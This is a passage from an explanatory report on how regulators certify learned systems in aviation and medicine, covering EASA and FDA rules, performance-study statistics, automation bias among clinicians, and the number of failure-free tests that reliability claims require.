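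EASA has funded research into practical methods for several of these steps, on which the whole approach depends. Its MLEAP project studied three topics that EASA describes as central to making AI assurance practicable: generalisation, the completeness and representativeness of data, and robustness.

### Rules in preparation

EASA sorts AI systems by how they share work with people. Level 0 systems only gather and analyse information, with no link to a decision. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems make decisions or act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention. These levels are unrelated to DO-178C's lettered levels. The dose checker would be at Level 1 if it advised a pharmacist and at Level 2 if it blocked orders itself while a pharmacist supervised.

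In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to AVweb, the proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist or cooperate with people. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

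In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a third issue of its concept paper, open for comment until 12 August. The paper is non-binding guidance for developers and regulators. It extends the earlier work to Level 3 and to *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns by trial and reward instead of from labelled examples. Reinforcement learning makes the data requirements harder to apply, because the model's own actions help determine which situations it encounters in training. Much of the evidence would depend on how closely the simulator resembles real flight.

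Unlike EASA, the FAA prefers to learn from individual applications before setting general standards. It began formal work on the subject in about 2022 and settles the requirements for each application in a document called an *issue paper*. Its 2024 roadmap distinguishes models that stay fixed after training from models that continue to learn in service, which would be much harder to certify because the evidence would describe an earlier version of the model. Starting from real cases keeps the requirements practical, but developers know less in advance about what the FAA will accept. EASA's approach gives developers earlier notice but risks producing rules for systems that nobody has yet tried to certify.

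The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been drafting a joint standard, numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It is meant to give trained models a development process comparable to the one in DO-178C. Drafts have circulated for several years, and its publication status in October 2026 is unconfirmed. The FAA recognises DO-178C through a separate advisory circular, and even after publication the new standard would need similar recognition to become an accepted route to approval.

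### What regulators have approved

The best-known candidate for approval is a system that uses AI to detect other aircraft. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said it could be certified early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment once in service. It is unconfirmed whether EASA did certify it. EASA's September 2026 account of its AI work describes assistance to aircrew as an application developers are exploring and names no approved airborne system.

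Other examples are easily mistaken for approvals. One competition finalist at EASA's AI conference that month was a cockpit system that helps crews organise information and compare options. Its developer says that the pilot remains the decision-maker, AVweb reports. Military & Aerospace Electronics describes current AI in commercial aviation as support for operations and decisions, and expects manufacturers to seek certification for narrow functions first. This section has no confirmed example of a regulator approving a learned function whose failure alone could be catastrophic, and the rule on single failures would forbid such a design anyway.

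An advisory role makes approval easier because it can lower the severity class. If a traffic detector only adds to the pilots' own lookout, its loss may count as minor, which permits a probability of about one in 1,000 per flight hour. This is a sensible way to introduce a learned system, but the lower class depends on pilots keeping up their own lookout. A detector that shows no traffic when another aircraft is near may be more dangerous than one that has visibly stopped working, especially if the crew has come to rely on it.

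The fault tree is weak where it relies on pilots to correct a failure, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. Assessors may instead assume that pilots will correct a failure if they can recognise it and have time to do so without excessive workload. That assumption is reasonable when a warning light signals the failure, but much harder to defend when a detector misses an aircraft, because the detector gives no sign that anything is wrong. EASA similarly says that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

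### Whether process evidence can carry a number

Manufacturers and regulators have disagreed about what an assurance level means, even for conventional systems. In comments on a 2016 EASA proposal, Airbus objected that assigning a level is not a safety objective. On this view, the level sets how much care developers should take, and the probability limits belong to a separate analysis of random failures. An advantage of this view is that nobody has to claim a failure probability that hasn't been measured.

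EASA partly accepted the comment but defended the link. A manufacturer must deal with development errors as well as random failures, and for development errors EASA translates "extremely improbable" into a level of confidence in the process, such as Level A. Otherwise, the safety objective would cover a broken wire but not a software mistake, although either could bring down the aircraft. EASA's position makes sense as a rule for deciding how much work to require, but it gives no way to calculate 10⁻⁹ from a completed set of objectives.

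Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini propose connecting process and probability by treating assurance as grounds for confidence that the software has no faults. If an assessor is justifiably 99% sure of this, there is at least a 99% chance that the software will never fail because of a design fault, however many hours the fleet flies. No feasible test could support a prediction that long. Justifying the 99% is difficult, but the claim is at least believable for a small, carefully checked program.

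The argument that a careful development process leaves software free of faults isn't believable for a camera-based detector that is known to miss some aircraft. Such a detector certainly has faults, so its reliability depends on how often they cause failures, and the development process does not reveal that. Developers can sometimes keep part of the argument by proving a narrower claim, for example that a small network with a few numerical inputs never recommends a turn towards a nearby aircraft. For images, they usually cannot state such a claim, because they cannot define mathematically what counts as an aircraft.

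The failure probability assigned to the learned component in the fault tree must therefore come from measured performance. Suppose tests support a claim that the detector misses at most one aircraft in 1,000, and the aircraft carrying it needs one detection per flight hour. If a miss could lead to a catastrophe, the remaining safeguards must fail at most once per million misses. They must meet that limit in the cases where the detector is prone to miss, such as an aircraft in haze.

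## How medical devices are tested and cleared

Regulators have approved far more learned systems in medicine than in aviation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) listed 1,614 AI-enabled medical devices in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). Most are for radiology. Device regulators ask the manufacturer to show that the benefit to patients outweighs the risk. Unlike the FAA, they rarely set a numerical limit on rare failures.

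### Intended use and the risk file

A manufacturer starts by stating the device's *intended use*: what it does, for which patients, who operates it and how its output is used in care. This statement serves much the same purpose as operating limits in other fields. It also helps determine whether the FDA regulates the software. US law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. One condition is that a health professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. A program that showed the pharmacist a published dose limit next to the order might qualify. A learned dose checker that only accepted or flagged orders probably would not, because it would give the pharmacist no basis to review.

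Device makers in most countries follow ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks. The manufacturer lists the hazards, estimates how likely and how severe the harm from each would be, and compares the result with acceptance criteria it wrote in advance. Unlike the FAA's table, the standard does not set permitted probabilities. If a risk is too high, the manufacturer must first try to make the design safer, then add protective measures such as alarms, and only then rely on warnings and training. It may accept a remaining risk if the medical benefit outweighs it.

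Software creates a difficulty here, because nobody agrees on how to calculate the probability that it will fail. IEC 62304, the standard for developing medical software, gets around this with a blunt rule. When manufacturers assign a software safety class, they must assume that the software will fail. The class then depends on the harm that could still follow once they have counted the safeguards outside the software:

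| Class | What could follow from a failure |
|---|---|
| A | No unacceptable risk |
| B | Unacceptable risk of a non-serious injury |
| C | Unacceptable risk of death or serious injury |

The rule requires manufacturers to assume that the software will fail, but not that the failure will cause harm. Suppose, again with invented figures, that doctors write a potentially lethal overdose once in 50,000 orders, and nurses stop 95% of the ones that reach them. If the checker misses every overdose, one order in a million leads to a patient receiving such an overdose. A manufacturer that finds this unacceptable must put the checker in Class C, which requires the most development work. A separate program that blocks any order above a fixed maximum could justify a lower class.

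This is a sensible way to decide how carefully to build a program, and it avoids inventing a probability. It also lets the manufacturer complete the classification without estimating how often the software fails. For a learned model, that estimate has to come from a performance study.

### Three routes to the US market

The FDA sorts devices by risk into Class I (low), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). These classes are separate from the lettered ones above. Most AI devices so far are in Class II and reached the market through *510(k) notification*, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, called the *predicate*. A new kind of low- or moderate-risk device can take the *De Novo* route. Class III devices need *premarket approval*, which requires clinical evidence from the manufacturer.

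*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* points out that a 510(k) notification does not require a prospective test on people. Gaps in the evidence can also build up, because a new device may be equivalent to a predicate that was itself equivalent to an older one. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* warns that these gaps can pass down the whole chain.

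Uneven capabilities make equivalence harder to judge. Two models may each detect 95% of the bleeds in a set of brain scans but miss different ones. If the older model misses mainly tiny bleeds that heal by themselves, while the newer one misses a few large ones, the newer model is much less safe despite the equal scores.

In 2018 the FDA used the De Novo route to authorise IDx-DR, one of the clearest cases of an AI system that works without a clinician. It detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, so a family doctor's practice can screen patients with no eye specialist present. The developer's trial enrolled 900 patients and required the system to detect at least 85% of those with the disease. It detected 87% and missed about one in eight.

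No aviation authority would accept a critical function that failed one time in eight. Accepting that failure rate in a device that screens diabetic patients is defensible, because a patient who is never screened may go blind, whereas a passenger who stays on the ground is safe. A medical device should be compared with the care patients would otherwise get, which also involves mistakes.

But a favourable balance across all patients can leave some of them worse off. Suppose 990 of 1,000 patients with bleeding in the brain have a common type and 10 have a rare one. Radiologists alone find 900 of the common bleeds and 9 of the rare ones. With a model's help they find 940 of the common bleeds but only 5 of the rare ones, because the model's negative results mislead them. The total rises from 909 to 945, but four patients with the rare type miss a diagnosis they would otherwise have had. Aviation's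 rules would not allow this trade-off, because they require a system to meet its target under every condition it is designed for.

### A performance study, step by step

Suppose a developer wants clearance for a model that flags bleeding on brain scans. It collects 1,000 scans from hospitals that supplied no training data. The *reference standard*, the medical term for a test oracle, is a panel of three specialists who read each scan without seeing the model's answer and decide by majority. They find bleeding in 300 scans and none in the other 700. If both the panel and the model overlook a faint bleed, the study counts the model's miss as a correct negative.

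*Sensitivity* is the share of positive cases that the model detects, and *specificity* is the share of negative cases that it marks as negative. The model flags 285 of the 300 scans with bleeds, a sensitivity of 95%, and marks 630 of the 700 other scans as negative, a specificity of 90%.

How far a doctor should trust a flag depends on these two measures and on how common bleeding is among the patients scanned. In the study, 285 of 355 flags were correct, or 80%. In an emergency department where only 3% of scans show bleeding, the same model would flag about 28 scans with bleeding and 97 without in every 1,000, so fewer than a quarter of its flags would be correct. Staff who see that many false alarms may start to ignore them.

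With only 300 positive cases, chance also matters. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity extends on either side of the estimate by:

1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 300) ≈ 0.025

The sensitivity is therefore 95%, plus or minus about 2.5 percentage points. That is a respectable result for a claim about the average patient with a bleed.

Splitting the cases into smaller groups quickly widens the margin of error. If half of the positive scans come from women, the margin for women is about 3.5 points. If the developer also divides the women's scans equally among three makes of scanner, each group has 50 positives and a margin of about 6 points. If the developer examines 20 groups, it should expect about one of them to look significantly worse than the rest by chance.

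A type of bleed that makes up 1% of the positives would appear in only three of the study's cases. If the model misses all three, its overall sensitivity is still 95%, and the pattern is hard to see among the 15 total misses. If it detects all three, the developer has learned very little, because a model that misses 60% of these bleeds would still do so about 6% of the time. To measure sensitivity for this type as precisely as for the whole, the developer would need 300 examples, which means collecting 30,000 positive scans at the natural rate. Searching hospital archives for the rare type is far cheaper, but a developer can do that only after someone has thought to look for it.

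### The FDA's guidance on AI devices

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) sets out what manufacturers should submit. The agency wants a confidence interval with every performance estimate, and results broken down by hospital, equipment and patient characteristics such as age, sex and disease severity. It wants test data that are independent of the training data and that developers cannot access. It also asks for a risk file and refers manufacturers to ISO 14971 and a companion document on machine learning.

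The FDA warns in the guidance that good results in some subgroups can mask poor ones in others, and that a device that performs badly in one subgroup may be unsafe for those patients, which could narrow its intended use. The agency considers AI devices especially prone to this problem because a model can learn quirks of a particular scanner or hospital that have nothing to do with the disease. Following the recommendations would reveal a dose checker's weakness on newborns if the study included enough of them. However, the recommendations do not specify how low a subgroup's failure rate must be, and they cannot reveal poor performance in a subgroup that nobody recorded in the data.

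The guidance has been a draft since January 2025 and is not binding. The FDA gave it second-tier priority in an earlier list of planned documents. On 1 October 2026, the agency moved it to the top tier for the coming 12 months, together with a first draft of guidance on generative AI (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

### Generative models

The FDA has authorised well over a thousand AI devices, but a spokesperson for its parent department told MedTech Dive in 2026 that none uses generative AI. Several generative products have a "breakthrough" designation, which gives a developer closer contact with reviewers but is not an approval. They include tools that draft reports on chest X-rays and, according to the Congressional Research Service, a patient app from RecovryAI. The FDA has also admitted some generative products to a pilot scheme in which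 companies collect data from real use without premarket authorisation. General-purpose chatbots, which many people consult about their health, are mostly outside the agency's oversight.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might evaluate generative AI devices. The agency acknowledged that the range of possible inputs and outputs "may be too large" for testing on a representative sample (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). It is considering an approach that borrows from how doctors qualify. A device would first undergo benchmark tests of its clinical knowledge, safety behaviour, communication and ability to generalise. It would then need evidence from clinical use or something close to it. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options for this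 second stage ranging from past patient records to a randomised trial, including *shadow deployment*, in which the system runs alongside normal care without affecting it.

The comparison with doctors is weakest at the first stage, because exams assume that someone who has the tested skills also has related ones, which is often untrue of language models. The second stage is a better check, and the FDA sensibly proposes to evaluate the finished product as patients or clinicians will use it, not just the underlying model. But clinical cases are expensive, and a few hundred would include few examples of rare task types, as with the rare bleed in the example.

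The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Monitoring would find some failures that no test could, but only after patients had been exposed to them. None of this is policy yet. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither draft nor final guidance. The agency set a deadline of 19 October 2026 for comments, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency has received more than 500, with no agreement among them.

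### The European Union

In the EU, private certification firms called *notified bodies* assess most medical software under the Medical Device Regulation. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher. It is in class III, the highest, if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. The dose checker might well be in class III. As in the United States, the manufacturer must show that benefits outweigh risks, and the law sets no maximum failure rate.

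The EU AI Act adds duties for AI in products that need such an outside assessment. Manufacturers will have to manage the quality of their data, provide for human oversight and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, which the Act does not quantify. These duties were to begin in stages from August 2026. Pala (2026) reports that in June the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products. Until then, existing device law still governs medical AI.

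### What evidence cleared devices had

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* compared the FDA's public records of 903 AI devices with the agency's recall database. Of these devices, 505 (56%) had a reported clinical performance study. Manufacturers had recalled 43 devices (4.8%), typically a little over a year after the FDA's decision. Recalls affected 2.6% of the devices with a reported study (13 of 505) and 7.5% of those without one (30 of 398). Among the studies of the 13 recalled devices, one gave results by sex and two gave results by age.

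*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps* counts individual recall events, so its numbers are larger. It links 60 of 950 devices to 182 events, most of them for diagnostic or measurement errors. Another cohort study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, also found that missing information about clinical performance was among the factors most strongly associated with a higher risk of recall.

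These associations do not prove that better studies prevent recalls. Careful companies may both run more studies and build better products, and a public summary may omit a study that the FDA saw. A recall rate of 5% is also not a failure rate. A manufacturer may recall a device for a fault unrelated to the model. A model that misses one rare type of bleed may never cause a recall, because each hospital sees only an occasional missed diagnosis.

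Evidence that these devices help patients is even rarer. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared* found that researchers had tested only three of the devices for their effect on patient outcomes. Improving outcomes is a stricter standard than diagnostic accuracy, because an accurate device helps patients only if clinicians act well on its results.

### Whether clinicians catch the errors

Manufacturers and regulators often defend thin evidence by arguing that most of these devices only assist. The radiologist still reads the scan, so a bleed the model misses does harm only if the radiologist misses it too. A model might miss 5% of bleeds and a radiologist alone 10%. If their misses are independent, together they miss only 0.5%.

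The best support for this defence comes from breast screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, about 53,000 women had AI-supported screening and as many had the usual reading by two radiologists. Screening detected 338 cancers in the AI-supported group and 262 in the other. Doctors later found cancers between screening rounds in 82 women in the AI-supported group and 93 in the other, so the extra detections were not accompanied by more missed cancers. The trial shows that radiologists and a good model can do well together overall, but it was not designed to measure what happens when the model is wrong.

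Experiments with planted errors show that wrong suggestions can mislead even experienced radiologists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced readers chose the correct grade 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

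Sarah Jabbour and colleagues found a similar effect in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), which tested 457 hospital clinicians on written cases. The clinicians' accuracy was 73% without AI. It was about 3 points higher with a standard model and 11 points lower with a deliberately biased one. Showing clinicians which parts of an X-ray had influenced the biased model did not significantly improve their accuracy.

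Clinicians have more information and more at stake in normal care than they did in either experiment, but the results still undermine the assumption of independence. If radiologists who see a negative result from the model catch only half of the bleeds it missed, radiologist and model together miss 2.5% of all bleeds, five times the figure calculated above.

In its draft guidance, the FDA recognises the problem and encourages manufacturers to test the clinician and the device as a team. But in January 2026 the agency removed a discussion of automation bias and time pressure from its guidance on which decision-support programs count as devices, according to Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026). More programs can therefore avoid review as aids to clinicians, including some used in a hurry, when clinicians are least able to check the advice.

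A hospital that relies on its pharmacists to catch the dose checker's errors would have to measure how often they catch them. A good checker makes few errors, so the hospital would need to plant some. If it planted an error in one of every ten orders, the pharmacists would soon become more suspicious than they would be on an ordinary night.

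## How many failure-free trials a reliability claim needs

The hospital wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that its dose checker accepts a potentially lethal overdose in fewer than one in 100,000 orders. It can do so if the checker processes about 300,000 representative orders without such a failure.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the checker fails on each order with probability *p* and the test orders are independent. It handles one order correctly with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* orders in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

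(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the left side is almost exactly e^(−*pn*), which equals 0.05 when *pn* is 2.996. The limit is therefore about 3/*n*. If the true failure probability were any higher, the checker would have had less than a 5% chance of passing.

Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. In *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, researchers planned to follow 1,250 patients who received an inhaled painkiller. If none had developed liver problems, they could have claimed a rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 cases in such a group even without the painkiller, so they added a comparison group.

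A single failure makes the required test more than half as long again:

| Claimed limit on failure probability | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ (one in 1,000) | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 10⁻⁵ (one in 100,000) | 300,000 | 470,000 | 630,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 6.3 billion |

The developer must choose the column before the test starts. Suppose it plans for no failures, sees one, and then extends the test to the length required when one failure is allowed. This gives a checker whose failure probability is exactly at the limit a second way to pass, raising its chance of passing from 5% to nearly 8%.

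A checker whose true failure probability is only just within the limit will probably fail the test. If that probability is half the limit, the checker has a 22% chance of completing the trials without a failure. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%. For a 95% chance of passing, the failure probability must be nearly 60 times lower than the limit.

The same rule applies to subgroups. If 1% of the 300,000 orders are for patients on dialysis, the test includes only 3,000 such orders, and a run with no failures limits the failure probability for this group to one in 1,000.

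The choice of what to count matters just as much. In an earlier example, doctors wrote a potentially lethal overdose once in 50,000 orders. At that rate, the 300,000 test orders would include about six overdoses, and a checker that missed half of all overdoses would fail on only one order in 100,000. Catching all six would be weak evidence of skill, because the miss rate could still be as high as 39% by the exact formula that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives for small trials. To show that the checker misses fewer than 1% of overdoses, the hospital would need to test it on about 300 of them. Finding that many among ordinary orders would take about 15 million orders, so the hospital would have to plant overdoses in the test instead.

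### Test time for systems that run continuously

For a system that runs continuously, testers count hours of operation instead of trials. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most 10⁻⁹. A system that just meets this requirement runs for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or about 1.14 million years, before it fails. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait for the first failure to 114 years.

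This requirement is ten times stricter than the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. A system that just meets it would fail once every 10¹⁰ hours on average, but a single failure gives little information about the rate. If a test stops at the first failure and is set to reject a good system 5% of the time, more than half the time it will accept a system that fails ten times as often. Reducing the risk of accepting the worse system to about 1% requires waiting for three failures, which would take an average of 342 years even with 10,000 copies running at once.

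### Why finding and fixing faults does not rescue the claim

Developers normally fix a program when it fails, so they might hope to predict its final reliability from how quickly it improves. A *reliability-growth model* fits a curve to the times between failures as developers remove faults, then extends the curve to the latest version.

Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier NASA experiment. In one program, six stages of debugging reduced the failure probability per input from 98% to 0.08%. On the fitted curve, each repair cut the failure probability to about a quarter of its previous value. A system that processes ten inputs a second would need a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input to meet the mission target, and the curve reaches that level after 23 repairs. But developers can't repair the 23rd fault until they find it, which would take about 340,000 years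 at that input rate. Across the six programs in the experiment, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These figures assume that a pattern seen over a few repairs continues through many more.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in test data from a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total test time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. Better models cannot solve this problem, because the failure record contains too little information about the remaining faults.

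A repair may also introduce a new fault, and the possible damage has no upper limit. This is a particular worry for learned models, because retraining a dose checker on the orders it got wrong changes weights it also uses for other orders. An assessor should therefore be wary of deleting a failure from the record after a repair. Bev Littlewood and David Wright showed in 1997 that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the calculation and assume the repair changed nothing.

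### What a clean record predicts

Bayesian inference gives a more direct prediction. The assessor starts with a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and multiplies each probability by the chance that a system with that failure rate would have produced the test results. The assessor then rescales the products to add up to one, which gives the *posterior*, the assessor's updated belief.

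Littlewood and Strigini used a prior meant to represent ignorance, in which no failure rate is favoured over another. After *t*₀ hours without failure, the probability that the system survives another *t* hours is then:

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000, but only about a 0.1% chance of running for a million more. Nearly the same formula applies to separate demands. If the hospital processes 1,000 orders a day, a system that handled 300,000 test orders without failure has an even chance of getting through the next ten months without one. This is consistent with the 95% claim, because a failure probability of one in 100,000 would still produce about three failures in that time.

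Real assessors know something about a system before testing it, and a stronger prior can shorten the test. The conclusion then depends mostly on the prior. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a system must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but the developer can test it for only 1,000 hours. The test can satisfy only an assessor who already put that chance at close to 50%.

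An obvious source for such a belief is the developer's record. If an assessor starts with no opinion about a development method and sees it succeed on all *n* products, the expected chance that it succeeds on the next one is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that chance is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the new product misses its target. The calculation assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. The same problem arises with two language models that have the same architecture and nearly the same training data.

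### Reasoning from the most pessimistic prior

Few assessors can justify a probability for every possible failure rate. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, they specify only the parts of the prior they can defend. As Salako and Zhao (2022) describe in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, the method then considers every prior consistent with those parts and reports the result least favorable to the claim.

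Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, from the development records, that the dose checker's failure probability is at most one in a million. The hospital needs 95% confidence that it is below one in 100,000. (These figures are again invented.) After a clean test, the most pessimistic prior puts all its weight on two points:

- It puts the 90% at exactly one in a million. This is the worst value the assessor's belief allows, and it makes a good checker's clean record as unremarkable as possible.
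- It puts the other 10% just above one in 100,000. A checker there breaks the claim by the smallest margin and so has the best chance of a clean record anyway.

If *a* is the initial confidence, *e* the engineering target and *b* the limit in the claim, the confidence after *n* clean trials is at least:

*a*(1 − *e*)ⁿ / [*a*(1 − *e*)ⁿ + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)ⁿ]

With these figures, the hospital needs about 83,000 failure-free orders instead of 300,000. If the assessor's initial confidence is only 50%, the number rises to about 327,000, so the prior does not reduce the testing needed. An assessor who starts at 95% needs no test, which is a good reason to examine closely where the initial confidence came from.

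Salako and Muhammad (2026) use this formula in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. Their assessor starts out 90% confident that a safety monitor in a self-driving car is wrong less than about once in nine billion decisions. The monitor would then need to make about 840 million decisions without an error for the assessor to be 95% confident that it is wrong less than once in a billion. That is well below the usual three billion, but few assessors could justify the initial 90% confidence.

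One failure can weaken the claim far more here than in the simple table. A pessimist could have placed the 90% belief on a checker that practically never fails. A single failure all but rules out that checker, leaving only the belief in a bad one, and no number of later successes can restore the claim. To prevent this, the assessor must also state a floor, the lowest failure probability the checker could plausibly have. With a floor of one in a billion, the dose checker would need about a million orders if it failed once, twelve times as many as if it never failed.

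A floor on the failure rate is easy to defend for a learned model, since nobody expects it to be perfect. The 90% confidence is much harder to justify if the model's capabilities are known to be uneven, because failures on a rare task type could push the overall failure rate above one in a million.

Records also need to include the type of failure. Salako and Muhammad compare an assessor who knows only that a monitor failed once with another who knows whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. If both assume a minimum only for the total failure rate, the first can eventually regain confidence in the monitor, but the second never can, because a good monitor might have been almost incapable of that particular error. The less detailed record therefore leads to the more favourable result. A hospital that logged "one error" without recording whether the checker missed an overdose or raised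 a needless flag could become overconfident in the same way.

A prior that looks mild can be very optimistic. In an example from *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025), a system must have a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands correctly. A uniform prior, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, requires 4,602 failure-free demands. The requirement rises to 46,861 if the assessor keeps only the total weight this prior gives to each of three ranges of failure probability, divided at one in a million and one in 10,000, and assumes the worst within each. With one failure, the requirements are 9,229 demands under the uniform prior and 52,320 under the worst-case assumption. Most of the apparent reduction in testing came from the uniform prior's shape within the ranges, for which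 an assessor would rarely have evidence.

### Rare demands and fast tests

Butler and Finelli's own figures contain an exception to their gloomy conclusion. A system that receives few demands can have a fairly high failure probability per demand and still fail rarely over time. If each test is also quick, a tester can work through centuries of demands in a much shorter period. For their mission target of 10⁻⁹ in ten hours and a test time of 0.1 seconds per input, the expected time to the first failure is:

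| Demands in operation | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 a day | 1.32 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

A system with one demand a day receives an average of 0.42 demands in ten hours, so it is allowed to fail on about one demand in 400 million. At 0.1 seconds each, 400 million tests take a little over a year. Showing the required reliability with 95% confidence would take three times as many tests, all without failure, which is about four years of testing. Butler and Finelli thought the exception had little practical use, because designers cannot slow down a flight controller to make it easier to test, and systems with fewer demands usually need more time to process each one.

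Language models fit the exception better than the software of 1993 did, because many copies of the same frozen model can answer test questions at once. If the dose checker takes two seconds per order, 100 copies can process 300,000 orders in 100 minutes. At one cent per order, the run would cost $3,000. With 10,000 copies, three billion orders would take only a week but cost $30 million.

Running copies of a model in parallel produces answers faster but does not supply new cases to test. A hospital with 1,000 orders a day needs ten months to accumulate 300,000 real orders, and more than 8,000 years to accumulate three billion. Running one order through the model a thousand times measures only how consistently the model handles that order. A developer could pool records from many hospitals or generate artificial orders, but would then have to show that these cases match the hospital's own.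 A model that makes ten decisions a second in a vehicle gains much less from parallel testing, because it stays in the top row of the table.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible. The limit is then whether assessors can trust the test software and the oracle. They also argue that the failure probability a test can support depends on the system and on how much evidence someone can afford to collect, and they reject the common reading of their earlier work that no test can ever support one below 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. That seems right, and for a language model most of the money would go on grading its outputs.

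### The cost of grading

If a pharmacist needs two minutes to decide whether the checker handled an order correctly, grading 300,000 orders would take 10,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work. At $60 an hour, that would cost $600,000, or 200 times the cost of running the model. Grading three billion orders would take 100 million hours.

Butler and Finelli had already noted that checking an answer can take much longer than producing it. Some tasks avoid this problem, such as writing mathematical proofs that a computer can verify, and dose checking partly avoids it. If a published dosing table covers 95% of the orders, a simple program can grade those, and the pharmacist has 15,000 left, or 500 hours of work. But the hospital could use the table instead of the model for the orders it covers, so the model is most useful for the orders that the pharmacist has to grade.

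A second language model could grade everything for a few thousand dollars, but Zhao warns that model judges have known biases, including favoring longer answers and their own. Human graders also make mistakes. In a study Zhao cites, language models trained to follow instructions gave more correct answers than earlier models but also more plausible wrong ones, and people overlooked some of these errors, especially on difficult questions.

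### Grading errors larger than the target

A grader that is right 99.9% of the time has an error rate 100 times the failure rate in the hospital's claim. The effect of its errors depends on whether it marks failures as successes or successes as failures.

Suppose the grader wrongly marks one correct decision in 1,000 as a failure. In a test of 300,000 orders, a checker exactly at the limit would produce about three real failures, and the grader would add about 300 false ones. Uncorrected, the estimated failure probability would be near one in 1,000 however good the checker was. The hospital can correct this by having a panel of specialists review every reported failure, which takes only about 150 hours if three specialists each spend ten minutes per case.

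Overlooked failures are more dangerous because nobody reviews an order that the grader has passed. If the grader overlooks a fraction *m* of real failures, a clean test supports a limit of:

3 / [*n*(1 − *m*)]

With *m* at 20%, 300,000 orders with no observed failures support a claim of at most one failure in 80,000 orders. To support a claim of one in 100,000, the hospital needs 375,000 orders, a modest increase if it knows *m*. The hospital can measure *m* by planting failures among the graded orders. A grader that catches all of 300 planted failures probably overlooks fewer than 1% of failures of that kind.

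The planted failures have to resemble the real ones, which is hard to ensure when capabilities are uneven. A model used as a grader may have learned from similar data to the checker. If both misread micrograms as milligrams in one hospital's abbreviations, *m* is close to 1 for that error, and a test of any length will appear free of failures. Zhao notes that, in general, agreement between judges cannot reveal a bias they share, and extra trials do not correct it. The remedy is to use reference cases that experts have checked another way, for example by following up on what happened to the patient.

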